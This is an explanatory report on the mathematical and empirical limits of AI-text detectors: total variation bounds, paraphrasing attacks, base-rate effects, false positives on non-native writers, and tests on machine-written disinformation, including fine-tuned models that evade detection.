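| "Great product." | 50% | 70% |
| "Works well." | 30% | 20% |
| "Broke in a week." | 20% | 10% |

The set with the largest gap contains only "Great product.", so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. A detector that flags only this sentence catches 70% of the machine reviews and wrongly flags 50% of the human ones. No rule can make the difference between these two rates larger than 20 points, however much computing power it uses.

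Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, expresses the same limit as an average error. If half of all texts are machine-written, even the best possible detector misclassifies at least ½ × (1 − TV) of them on average, or 40% in this example. Error-free detection would require a TV of 1.

### The bound on AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, which a journal published in 2025, used TV to limit the AUROC of any detector:

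AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts from the fact that a detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. A detector traces a curve as its threshold changes, across a square with the false positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side, both from 0 to 1. AUROC is the area under that curve. The curve can't go above a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees to the top. The corner above this line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula for the maximum AUROC.

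| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, a detector can reach an AUROC of 0.875, but at a 1% false positive rate it would still miss about half of the machine texts.

Even an ideal detector can fall short of the AUROC limit, because its ROC curve may touch the bounding line at only one threshold. For the three product reviews, the best achievable AUROC is 0.605, below the limit of 0.68.

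### The paraphrasing experiments

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested how well detectors withstand paraphrasing. In one experiment, Llama-2-13B wrote texts based on news articles, and the smaller Llama-2-7B paraphrased them five times, each time starting from its previous version. The table shows the share of texts that five of the detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Original text | After one round | After five rounds |
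|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 99.2% | 65.2% | 47.6% |
| DetectGPT (best version) | 61.2% | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Longformer, a trained detector | 77.2% | 47.6% | 43.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 64.8% | 60.0% | 52.4% |
| MAGE, a trained detector | 45.7% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

Most of the drop in detection came in the first round, and two of the trained detectors were barely affected. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that trained detectors did better because their training data included some of the same human texts.

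In another experiment, a paraphraser with only 222 million parameters rewrote 1,000 passages from GPT-2. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598, but RoBERTa-large still detected about 92% of the passages, down from 100%. RoBERTa-large's detection rate fell to 80% when the attacker could make ten paraphrases of each passage and keep the one the detector rated most likely to be human. The paper's introduction reports larger drops, to 0.252 for DetectGPT and 60% for RoBERTa-large, but does not identify the setting.

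Watermarks were also vulnerable to paraphrasing. DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters, reduced the detection of one watermark from 99.8% to below 20% in five rounds. Human raters, who judged versions of only 20 passages, gave one of the top two scores to 70% of DIPPER's paraphrases for keeping the content and to 89% for language quality.

The detectors date from 2019 to 2024 and include none of today's leading commercial products. The experiments also don't test the theorem, because a detector can fail even when TV is high. A paraphraser is a language model, and another detector could learn the patterns in its writing, much as the best entries in the RAID contest learned to recognise altered text.

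### How large is TV in practice?

The theorem rules out good detection only if TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as models improve, and they support this with two small experiments. In one, larger networks more closely imitated an artificial language whose exact probabilities were known. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2 produced text closer to the web text on which OpenAI had trained them.

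Nobody can calculate TV directly for real writing, because there are too many possible texts. For the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Grouping can hide differences between human and machine text but can't create any, so it tends to make TV look smaller than it is. GPT-2 is also a base model, and the trend may not hold for chat models. Most of the detectors tested in RAID caught chat models' text more easily than base models' text.

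A detector's accuracy sets a minimum for TV. In a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1 (Garland, 2026, *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*). If a detector is right 95% of the time, TV is at least 0.9 for the kind of text tested. Pangram's results in the BFI study imply a TV of roughly 0.97 or more for ordinary chatbot passages of a few hundred words.

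Garland points out that one detector's poor result does not establish the limit of detection, since a better detector might find differences that the tested one missed. Pangram missed nearly all the abstracts from a rewriting tool, which was a serious practical failure but did not show that those abstracts were indistinguishable from human writing.

### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that detection is possible whenever the distributions of human and AI text differ at all, provided the detector gets enough samples from the same source.

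Suppose 40% of human posts and 50% of machine posts end with a question, and the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine posts is 0.1. A detector that sees one post and may flag only 1% of human posts can catch at most 11% of machine posts. But in 1,000 independent posts from one source, a human would end about 400 with a question and a machine about 500. Chance typically moves these counts by only about 16. A detector that flags any source with at least 450 such posts would be wrong about fewer than one in 1,000 human sources and fewer than one in 1,000 machine sources.

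For a TV of δ per sample and a target AUROC of ε, the proof gives this number of samples as sufficient:

n = (1/δ²) × ln( 2 / (1 − ε) )

Halving TV thus quadruples the number of samples. For an AUROC of 0.99, the formula gives:

| TV for one sample | Samples |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 133 |
| 0.1 | 530 |
| 0.05 | 2,120 |
| 0.01 | about 53,000 |

These numbers are somewhat too low to guarantee that AUROC. The proof assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC limit, which is untrue for the three product reviews. Correcting this step multiplies the numbers by about 1.7 but doesn't change how they grow.

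Chakraborty and colleagues also describe the formula as a requirement, although fewer samples can be enough. If 10% of a machine's posts contain a phrase that people never use, TV could be as low as 0.1, yet there would be a 99.5% chance of finding the phrase at least once in 50 of its posts.

Their experiments support the general idea, but less strongly than the reported figures suggest. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two passages from the same source instead of one. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, combining two independent passages should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The researchers built the pairs from a small pool of passages, so training and test pairs may have shared some, which would inflate the result.

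### Length and the quality of the model

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, had already linked detection to perplexity. They used it to measure how well a model predicts human writing in general, not how predictable one suspicious text is. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some lowest possible perplexity. For an ideal detector with a fixed false positive rate, the miss rate falls with the number of tokens *n* roughly as

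miss rate ≈ exp( −n × D ), where D = log(model's perplexity) − log(lowest possible perplexity)

A better model makes detection harder, but longer texts can make up for it. Suppose the lowest possible perplexity is 9.5 and a model reaches 10. D is then 0.051, and the miss rate for 100 tokens is about 0.6%. If a better model reaches 9.6, D drops to 0.010 and the miss rate rises to about 35%. The detector would then need about 490 tokens to bring the miss rate back to 0.6%.

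Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity of human writing. The formula also describes only the long-run trend for a detector that knows both distributions exactly, and it assumes that the program picks tokens according to the model's unaltered probabilities. A cut-off like Grover's breaks this assumption and can make long texts easy to detect even if the model predicts human writing very well.

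A longer text also gives a detector another kind of evidence. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the log-perplexity of a long generated text approaches the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. A long text without this property is therefore unlikely to come from that model. Very few grammatically correct texts have the property, but checking for it requires the model's probabilities.

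### One post and a thousand posts

Chakraborty and colleagues use a Twitter account as an example of a source with many samples. But posts from one account often share a subject or prompt, or reply to each other, so they aren't independent. A thousand posts that repeat 20 messages may provide little more evidence than 20 posts.

The researchers offer a second formula for dependent text, which adds terms for the strength of the dependence and the size of each group of related samples. Those terms grow as related posts accumulate. If the dependence is strong compared with TV, the formula never gives a sufficient number of samples.

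The calculation also treats a human account's posts as random samples of everyone's writing, but an account usually belongs to one person. Someone who ends half of their posts with a question would produce about 500 such posts in 1,000, and the detector would almost certainly flag the account. Collecting more posts would make this mistake more certain. An account that mixes human and machine posts equally would have about 450 posts ending with a question, which is at the threshold.

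Garland examines how these differences between writers affect detection. If 10% of students' writing is within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 of a machine's, any detector that catches 80% of machine essays must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest essays on average. If even one student writes that close to the machine, a detector that keeps every student's false positive rate at or below 1% can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

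These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many students write like a machine. Garland considers them plausible partly because seven detectors in a 2023 study flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers. Poor detectors could also explain that result. Schnell contrasts the result with a study of graduate admissions essays, in which purpose-built detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers.

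*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) provides more direct evidence that having many documents helps detection. The researchers first tested existing evasion methods on Reddit comments. Across these tests, a detector that compares writing style had an average AUROC of 0.95, against 0.70 for Binoculars, although the style detector had the advantage of 100 examples from the original generator.

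They then trained a paraphraser to both imitate a particular person's style and avoid detection. With only one document to judge, all their detectors failed, including the one based on style. As the number of documents grew, human and machine writing became distinguishable again.

A propagandist can respond by spreading a thousand posts across a thousand accounts. An investigator then has to work out which accounts belong together before combining their posts.

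### When editing removes the difference

Chakraborty and colleagues make an exception for cases where human and machine text have identical distributions, and an attacker can try to produce such a case. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* attributes much of the disagreement about detection to different assumptions about human editing and how people use the models.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) calculates how much editing would make machine text undetectable in a simplified model of text, where each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. In one example, the human writer most similar to the machine gives every token at least 80% of the probability the machine gives it, and sometimes exactly 80%. Replacing 20% of the machine's tokens with suitable alternatives can then reproduce that person's writing exactly,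 so a detector can't distinguish the two however much text it has. If less than 20% is replaced, an ideal detector's error rate falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

To reach that boundary, an attacker would need to know both sets of probabilities and use them to choose the replacements. Ordinary edits don't do this, and detectors can be made more resistant to them. Li and colleagues limited how much any single token could count against classifying a text as machine-written. When 20% of the machine text was randomly replaced with human text, this limit raised Binoculars' detection rate by 27 percentage points at a target false positive rate of 5%.

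*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated paraphrasing can also bring machine text steadily closer to human writing, under certain conditions and with enough human examples. The paper doesn't test this on real text.

### Classifying a text and certifying its author

Even a total variation (TV) distance of 1 would not settle who is responsible for a text. Schnell separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether a text resembles human or machine writing (classification), which process produced it (attribution), and what evidence connects it to a particular person (authentication). There may also be a question of compliance, such as whether a student used only the help that a teacher allowed.

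A detector's flag on a political post may be good evidence that a model chose the words, but identifying the person who ran the model takes more evidence, and showing that they intended to deceive takes still more. A detector has only the finished text, while a teacher can gather new evidence by asking a student to explain an argument or apply it to a new example.

Schnell's own paper is an example of mixed authorship. GPT-5.6 Pro suggested early structures and wrote parts of the first drafts. Schnell then rewrote most sections, corrected errors and took responsibility for the result. Readers know this because he recorded it, and no detector could have worked it out from the final wording.

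## What do small error rates mean when millions of texts are checked?

Even if a detector wrongly flags only one human text in a hundred, most of its flags can be wrong if very few of the texts it checks are machine-written. The share of flags that are correct depends on how often the detector flags human texts, how often it misses machine-written ones, and the base rate, which is the share of checked texts that are machine-written.

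### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a platform checks a million posts and 2% of them are machine-written. That makes 20,000 machine posts and 980,000 human ones. If the detector catches 90% of the machine posts, it flags 18,000 of them. The number of human posts it flags depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
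|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 19,600 | 48% |
| 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 18,000 | 98 | 99.5% |

The last row matches the rate that Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, gives for his detector in 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*.

For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

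share of flags that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The share of texts that are machine-written can matter as much as the quality of the detector. Schnell considers a detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of all essays are machine-written, only 16% of its flags are correct, but this rises to 95% if half of all essays are machine-written.

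*Against Claudefishing* (Best, 2026) cites an estimate by Pangram that machine text makes up as much as 40% of the text on some social media. If 400,000 of a million posts were machine-written, and a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones, about 98% of its flags would be correct. But few of the flagged posts might be disinformation. If 1,000 of the machine posts were disinformation (an assumed figure) and the detector caught 900 of them, they would make up only about one in 400 flags.

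A detector's score can also hide the base rate. Schnell imagines an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". That number might be a probability, a rescaled score or the estimated share of sentences that look machine-written. Even if it is a probability, it holds only for the mix of texts that the maker used to calibrate it. If half of those texts were machine-written, 98% means that the evidence favours a machine by 49 to 1. In a class where only 2% of essays are machine-written, the odds before the check are 49 to 1 in favour of a human. The two cancel out, so the essay is equally likely to be human or machine-written.

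### What a strict threshold costs

The table above assumes that the detector catches 90% of machine posts at every false positive rate, but a detector with a stricter threshold catches fewer of them. Suppose that lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% also lowers the detection rate from 90% to 50%. The detector now flags 10,000 machine posts and 980 human ones, down from 18,000 and 9,800. The share of its flags that are correct rises from 65% to 91%, but it misses 10,000 machine posts instead of 2,000.

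A better detector loses less when its threshold goes up, as Pangram did under the 0.5% cap that Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested.

### Who bears the false positives

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between writers. At a rate of 0.1%, the platform wrongly flags 980 of its 980,000 human posts. Suppose a tenth of those posts come from people whose writing style raises their rate to 0.5%. Those people would receive 490 of the false flags, or half, and everyone else would have a rate of about 0.06%.

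The best-known evidence of such a difference is a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers. Schnell writes that Weixin Liang and colleagues used 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English. Eighteen of the essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity, which several early detectors used as a sign of machine writing. People who write in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions, so a language model can easily predict their text. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

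These figures describe the detectors of 2023 and are a poor guide to today's best tools. The study that found no bias against non-native speakers in essays from a graduate admissions exam also used detectors built for that exam, while Liang and colleagues tested general tools on essays the tools were not built for.

Another weakness of comparing groups of writers is that the groups may also differ in subject, purpose and training. *Style as a Confound*, from August 2026, avoids this by comparing each document before and after editing, so both versions have the same author and subject. Its 135,389 pairs come from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. Non-native speakers wrote the originals, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, between 2018 and 2025, and native speakers edited them. Company policy let the editors use AI only to catch mechanical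 errors such as wrong punctuation.

Editing shifted the scores of seven of the study's 13 detectors, all openly available, enough to matter in practice. The table shows false positive rates for six of the 13 on documents from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were common.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
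| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI's GPT-2 detector) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank (a simple measure of predictability) | 100% | 100% |

MAGE flagged fewer documents after a native speaker had edited them, which fits the pattern that Liang and colleagues found, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged more. Non-native writers are therefore at a disadvantage with some detectors and possibly at an advantage with others. The study can't measure the size of either effect because it has no documents that native speakers wrote from the start.

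The very high rates in the table are weak evidence of how these detectors would perform with better settings. The researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5, without adjusting that threshold for any detector. A detector that flags every human document probably has its threshold in the wrong place. The changes between the two versions are better evidence. Heavier editing generally went with larger changes. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. Still, the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes.

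The effects were smaller for documents from 2023 onwards. The researchers suggest that recent writing is closer to the kind of text used to train detectors. Some authors may also have had a chatbot polish their manuscripts before submitting them, which would have left the editors less to change.

Other groups may be at risk too, but the evidence on current commercial tools is thin. SAN's *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* mentions a 2025 study in which some detectors flagged neurodivergent writers more often than other writers. That study included OpenAI's GPT-2 detector but not Pangram. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* describes a test in which a teacher ran Pangram on 278 student responses from before ChatGPT's launch, and it rated all of them as human. With a sample of that size, the actual false positive rate for this kind of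 writing could still be as high as about 1%.

A 1% false-positive rate matters for someone whose work is checked repeatedly. A student who submits 40 honest essays would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a person's style carries over from one essay to the next. Most students would then never get a flag, while a few would get several, and a teacher might take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

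### Labels, reviews and penalties

OpenAI released its own detector to the public on January 31, 2023. The company's notice, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), presents such tools as helpful against false claims that a person wrote a machine-generated text. According to the news site DIGIT, OpenAI warned users not to make the tool's results their main basis for decisions and said it was very unreliable on texts of 1,000 characters or fewer.

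In OpenAI's evaluations, its detector caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. On the million posts above, those rates would produce 5,200 correct flags and 88,200 false ones, so about 94% of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023.

Publishers and editors now have much better detectors, but also some very bad ones. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* reports a 2026 test of five detectors on ten of the Guild's own articles, all from 2022 or earlier. Pangram rated every article 0% machine-written, Originality.ai gave none more than 1%, and Grammarly none more than 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ran from 5% to 76%, with four articles above 50%. Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71% machine-written.

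Testing ten articles can reveal a bad detector, but it is too small a test to show that a detector is reliable. A detector that wrongly flags one in four articles like these would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. The Guild also tested only human writing, as The Decoder points out in *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly.

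The Guild advises publishers never to cancel a contract or pull a book because of a detector's result alone, and says that doing so would breach the contract. It wants publishers to disclose their methods and give authors a full chance to defend themselves. Under those rules, a publisher could still start a review because a detector flagged a book.

It is hard to defend yourself against a flag that nobody can explain. The Decoder reports that Spero has described Pangram as essentially a black box that can't explain its verdicts in detail. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes writers who say that editors falsely accused them and who wonder what triggered the result. Some authors have told the Guild that they changed their style to avoid sounding like AI, so the fear of a false flag harms even people who never receive one.

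Substack uses flags as labels. Best, its chief executive, announced on July 21, 2026, that readers could scan posts, notes and comments of more than 100 words with Pangram. Only the person who asks for a scan sees the result. Writers can scan their drafts, add a statement about their working methods, and report and remove scans they consider mistaken. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the scans don't affect how readers discover posts and that writers can switch detection off for their own work.

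These choices limit the harm from false positives. The minimum length also excludes the very short texts on which Pangram makes more mistakes. But propagandists can also switch detection off, so the feature offers little protection against disinformation. Best says that Substack is considering letting readers set preferences for what it recommends. If those preferences relied on Pangram's results, a writer who was falsely flagged could lose readers.

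A detector's label can become an accusation once readers share it. Pangram rated one of the five winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize as 100% AI-generated, and readers made the result public. The Guild reports that the prize's organisers and *Granta*, which published the work, stood by the story and noted that detectors are imperfect. The organisers also said they were reviewing their selection process.

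A detector's score and its low average error rate can't settle whether a particular flagged story was written by AI. If readers scanned a million human-written stories with a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000, they would get about 100 false flags. Those would attract attention, while hardly anyone would hear about the stories that passed.

The organisers of the NeurIPS conference rejected 18% of the submissions to one track without review because they had been flagged as machine-written. Nobody knows exactly how many of those papers were machine-written, but the number of false flags can't exceed the false positive rate multiplied by the number of submissions. For every 1,000 submissions, the organisers rejected 180. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, at most ten of those 180 would be human-written, or fewer than 6%. At Pangram's own estimate of one in 10,000, there would probably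 be none. The calculation depends on the rate being right for this kind of paper, and it doesn't settle whether rejection is a fair response to a correct flag.

### Why a review can tolerate more errors

How certain a flag must be depends on what happens next. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged text is machine-written. Acting on the flag does more good than harm on average when

p > harm / (harm + benefit)

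where "harm" is the damage from acting against a human text and "benefit" is the gain from acting against a machine text. If punishing an innocent writer is 99 times as bad as letting one machine-written text pass, *p* has to be above 99%.

For the million posts, a detector that catches 90% of machine text would need a false positive rate of about 0.019%, or one human post in 5,400, to reach that level. If the strict threshold lowers the detection rate to 50%, the false positive rate must fall to about 0.01%. A threshold that is safe enough for accusing individuals can therefore miss half the machine posts.

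In a review, a false flag mostly wastes the reviewer's time, as long as the post stays up and nobody tells the public about the flag. If the harm from a wasted check is a quarter of the benefit of finding a machine post, checking flags is worthwhile when *p*, the share of flags that are correct, is above 20%. Even the loosest setting in the first table meets that standard, with 27% of its flags correct.

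A platform can also rank posts by detector score instead of setting a threshold, and have reviewers start at the top. Suppose reviewers have time for 10,000 posts a day. If they picked posts at random, about 200 would be machine-written. If they picked at random from flagged posts, about 2,700 would be machine-written at a 5% false positive rate, and about 6,500 at a 1% rate. Starting with the highest scores should find even more. Ranking also works when a detector's threshold is badly set, as long as the detector puts texts in roughly the right order.

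A reviewer can improve on the detector's flag only by using other evidence. When 65% of flags are correct, the odds that a flagged post is machine-written are a little under 2 to 1. If the reviewer then finds a posting pattern that is 20 times as common among automated accounts as among ordinary ones, the odds rise to about 37 to 1, or a probability of 97%. This assumes that the pattern is unrelated to the features of the text that caused the flag.

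Adding a second text detector usually helps less than it would if the two detectors' errors were unrelated, because detectors tend to make mistakes on the same texts. In the TOEFL experiment, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays as AI-written. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most.

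## How well do detectors catch machine-written disinformation in tests?

Detectors can recognise chatbot-written news articles about false stories, and the best ones also catch most chatbot posts on social media. But they miss nearly everything from a model that has been fine-tuned (trained further) on real posts to write like the people who posted them. Few of these tests used false claims, so part of the evidence must come from other kinds of text.

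Several features of disinformation make it hard to detect. Many posts are only a sentence or two long and contain slang, hashtags and misspellings, whereas developers have mostly built detectors for longer, tidier prose. Campaign operators write in their audience's language and may edit or translate the model's output. People checking the posts rarely know which model was used, and if the operators fine-tuned their own, the checkers can't get samples from it to train a detector.

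A disinformation campaign doesn't always need false claims. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) is mainly about astroturfing, in which someone produces many posts to make an opinion look more popular than it is. Each post may express a view that real people hold, so fact-checking doesn't help. The posts mislead readers about how many people are speaking, so it helps to know whether a machine wrote them.

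### Early tests on news and tweets

*Detecting computer-generated disinformation* (Stiff and Johansson, 2021) describes an early test of this kind at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Stiff and Johansson tested the larger version of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and a copy they had trained further on a mix of news, tweets and Reddit comments. Half of the texts in each test were written by humans, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

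| Machine text | Average length in tokens | Original detector | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from the largest Grover | 571 | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| Tweets from GPT-2 | 21 | 66.6% | 82.2% |
| Reddit comments from GPT-2 | 17 | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| Tweets from 23 bot accounts | 31 | 77.6% | 67.8% |
| Texts from GPT-3 | 530 | 72.1% | 81.5% |

The further training, which included texts like those in the first three rows, helped with GPT-2's tweets but made the detector worse at recognising the bot accounts. Those accounts imitated real Twitter users and ran on several kinds of language model. The original detector's accuracy on Reddit comments fell from 69.3% to 58.5% when a second program steered GPT-2 towards negative comments.

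Deliberate misspellings reduced detection far more. Altering about one word in 18 lowered the original detector's catch rate on machine-written Yahoo answers from 67.9% to 0.4%. The program that chose the misspellings could test them against the detector. RAID's misspellings, which didn't target any particular detector, reduced detection much less.

The further-trained detector's accuracy on GPT-2's tweets rose from 82.2% to 98.9% when it judged ten tweets together instead of one. This is consistent with the mathematics, in which larger samples make detection easier. Most of the texts were ordinary news, reviews and posts, despite the paper's title, and the generators are long out of date.

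### News articles about false stories

*Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on false stories. The researchers took 20 false narratives from professional fact-checkers, such as the claims that vaccines cause autism and that Ukraine hosts secret American biological laboratories. Ten models each wrote six articles per narrative, 1,200 in all. For comparison, the researchers collected 73 false articles that people had written about the same narratives.

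The best of 13 detectors at recognising machine-written disinformation was a version of ELECTRA, a small network, trained on news articles by people and by ChatGPT. Its AUROC was 0.97, although its training hadn't included disinformation. GPTZero reached 0.89, ZeroGPT 0.81, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector 0.68 and Grover 0.59.

Some features of the test made the detectors look better. Vykopal and colleagues chose each detector's threshold using the same articles on which they measured its errors, and they describe the results as a theoretical maximum. The best threshold for GPTZero was 0.14, so someone who used 0.5 would probably have missed more machine articles. The 1,200 texts also included refusals and articles with disclaimers, which are easy to spot and of little use to a propagandist. One model, Falcon, responded to 46 of its 120 requests with texts of this kind.

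The test included only 73 human-written articles, too few to measure how the detectors would perform at the very low false positive rates that a large platform needs.

### Short posts in 22 languages

For *MultiSocial*, Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) collected about 58,000 human posts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Discord, WhatsApp and Gab, which is known for more toxic content. Seven models then each paraphrased the posts in three rounds, bringing the total to 472,097 texts.

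The ten detectors that hadn't been trained on this collection did poorly. The best had an AUROC of 0.76, and Binoculars reached 0.72. Seven networks that Macko and colleagues trained on the posts scored between 0.95 and 0.98. Detectors can therefore identify short, informal posts if developers have suitable examples to train them on. Length wasn't the main obstacle, since the Discord posts were the shortest, with a median of nine words, and the easiest to classify.

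The trained detectors often did worse on languages and platforms they weren't trained on. Detectors trained only on English posts from Telegram had an average AUROC of 0.96 on English and 0.97 on Hungarian, but 0.78 on Catalan and 0.73 on Chinese. When the same amount of training text was split among English, Spanish and Russian, the result for Chinese rose to 0.86. Detectors trained on Discord posts scored 0.82 on Twitter posts, compared with 0.98 for those trained on Twitter posts.

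Using one threshold for every language causes another problem. One zero-shot method scored above 0.75 in 20 of the 22 languages when each was tested separately, but only 0.75 when all of them were combined. It probably gives texts higher scores in some languages than in others, so a score that suggests machine writing in one language may be normal for human writing in another. A platform would then need a separate threshold for each language, and enough human-written posts to set it.

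The machine texts in this collection are rewordings of ordinary posts. Dawkins and colleagues object that a campaign is unlikely to work this way, because it would have to request three rewrites of every post. In their test, GPTZero's accuracy was 77.5% on GPT-4o's third paraphrase and 94.5% on posts that GPT-4o wrote from a description of the topic. Paraphrase tests may therefore understate how well detectors recognise posts that a chatbot writes from scratch.

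### Models fine-tuned on real posts

Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada tested what a moderately capable propagandist could do. They collected 11,000 English tweets from before March 2022, split evenly across 11 topics, including abortion, Brexit, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Four chat models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models from Meta) then wrote 505,159 posts on the same topics. Some requests included a human tweet to reword, while others only described a tweet's subject and its author's opinion.

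The researchers also fine-tuned each of the four models on unrelated tweets from 2019 and gave the new versions the same topic descriptions. The table compares ordinary GPT-4o with a version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets. "Caught" means the share of machine posts the detector flags when it also flags 1% of human posts.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary GPT-4o | Accuracy, fine-tuned GPT-4o | Caught, ordinary | Caught, fine-tuned |
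|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, retrained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% | 100% | 12.9% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% | 85.8% | 0.5% |
| Binoculars | 56.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| An open ChatGPT detector | 55.1% | 51.0% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 38.0% | 51.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

GPTZero, the only commercial product in the study, detected most of the ordinary chatbot posts. On posts from each of the eight fine-tuned models, its accuracy was between 49.4% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Three free detectors were close to useless even on ordinary GPT-4o posts.

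Suppose again that a platform checks a million posts, of which 20,000 are machine-written. With a false positive rate of 1%, GPTZero would wrongly flag 9,800 human posts. It would also correctly flag about 17,200 of the machine-written posts if they came from the ordinary GPT-4o, but only about 100 if they came from the fine-tuned version. In the second case, about 1% of the flagged posts would be machine-written, compared with 2% of all posts.

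The first row of the table is an ideal case, because the researchers trained RoBERTa on thousands of posts from the same model it had to detect. A defender who could train it only on ordinary GPT-4o posts would get 50.5% accuracy on the fine-tuned model. Training on posts from a similar model, a GPT-4o fine-tuned on fewer tweets, gave 69.4%.

Dawkins and colleagues conclude that access to a closely related model isn't a workable solution. Training a detector on a related model lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 78.2% for the smallest Llama, but for GPT-4o the related model was nearly as useful as the real one. The bigger problem was that even a detector trained on the right model missed most of that model's posts at a low false positive rate.

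Giving a detector the generator's own probabilities didn't solve the problem either. For the larger Llama model, a detector that used them was right 92.8% of the time on ordinary posts and 65.3% of the time on posts from the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets. Grover's success at detecting its own news articles therefore doesn't carry over to short posts like these.

### How fine-tuning removes the chatbot style

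Chat training gives models habits that show even in a single post. Dawkins and colleagues compared random pairs of human and GPT-4o posts. The share of pairs in which the GPT-4o post had more emojis exceeded the share in which the human post had more by 92 percentage points before fine-tuning and 5 points after. Fine-tuning also shortened GPT-4o's posts from an average of about 210 characters to 150, close to the human average of 140. The fine-tuned models swore about as often as people did, whereas chat models mostly avoid swearing.

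Fine-tuning on real posts makes a model more likely to use their wording and weakens the habits it learned in chat training. A detector trained to recognise those habits then has little evidence to use. A zero-shot detector probably fails because its scoring model gives the new word choices about the same probability as a person's. Dawkins and colleagues measured style and detection separately, so they didn't prove that the change in style caused the failure. But the explanation fits RAID's finding that base models are harder to detect than chat models.

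The fine-tuned GPT-4o still used fewer hashtags than people did, and its links and mentions of other users were unconvincing. The researchers removed links and mentions from all posts before testing the detectors, because they assumed that an attacker could add realistic ones separately. When they left the links and mentions in, the retrained RoBERTa's accuracy on the fine-tuned GPT-4o rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. An attacker who only fine-tunes a model would therefore be somewhat easier to catch than the table suggests.

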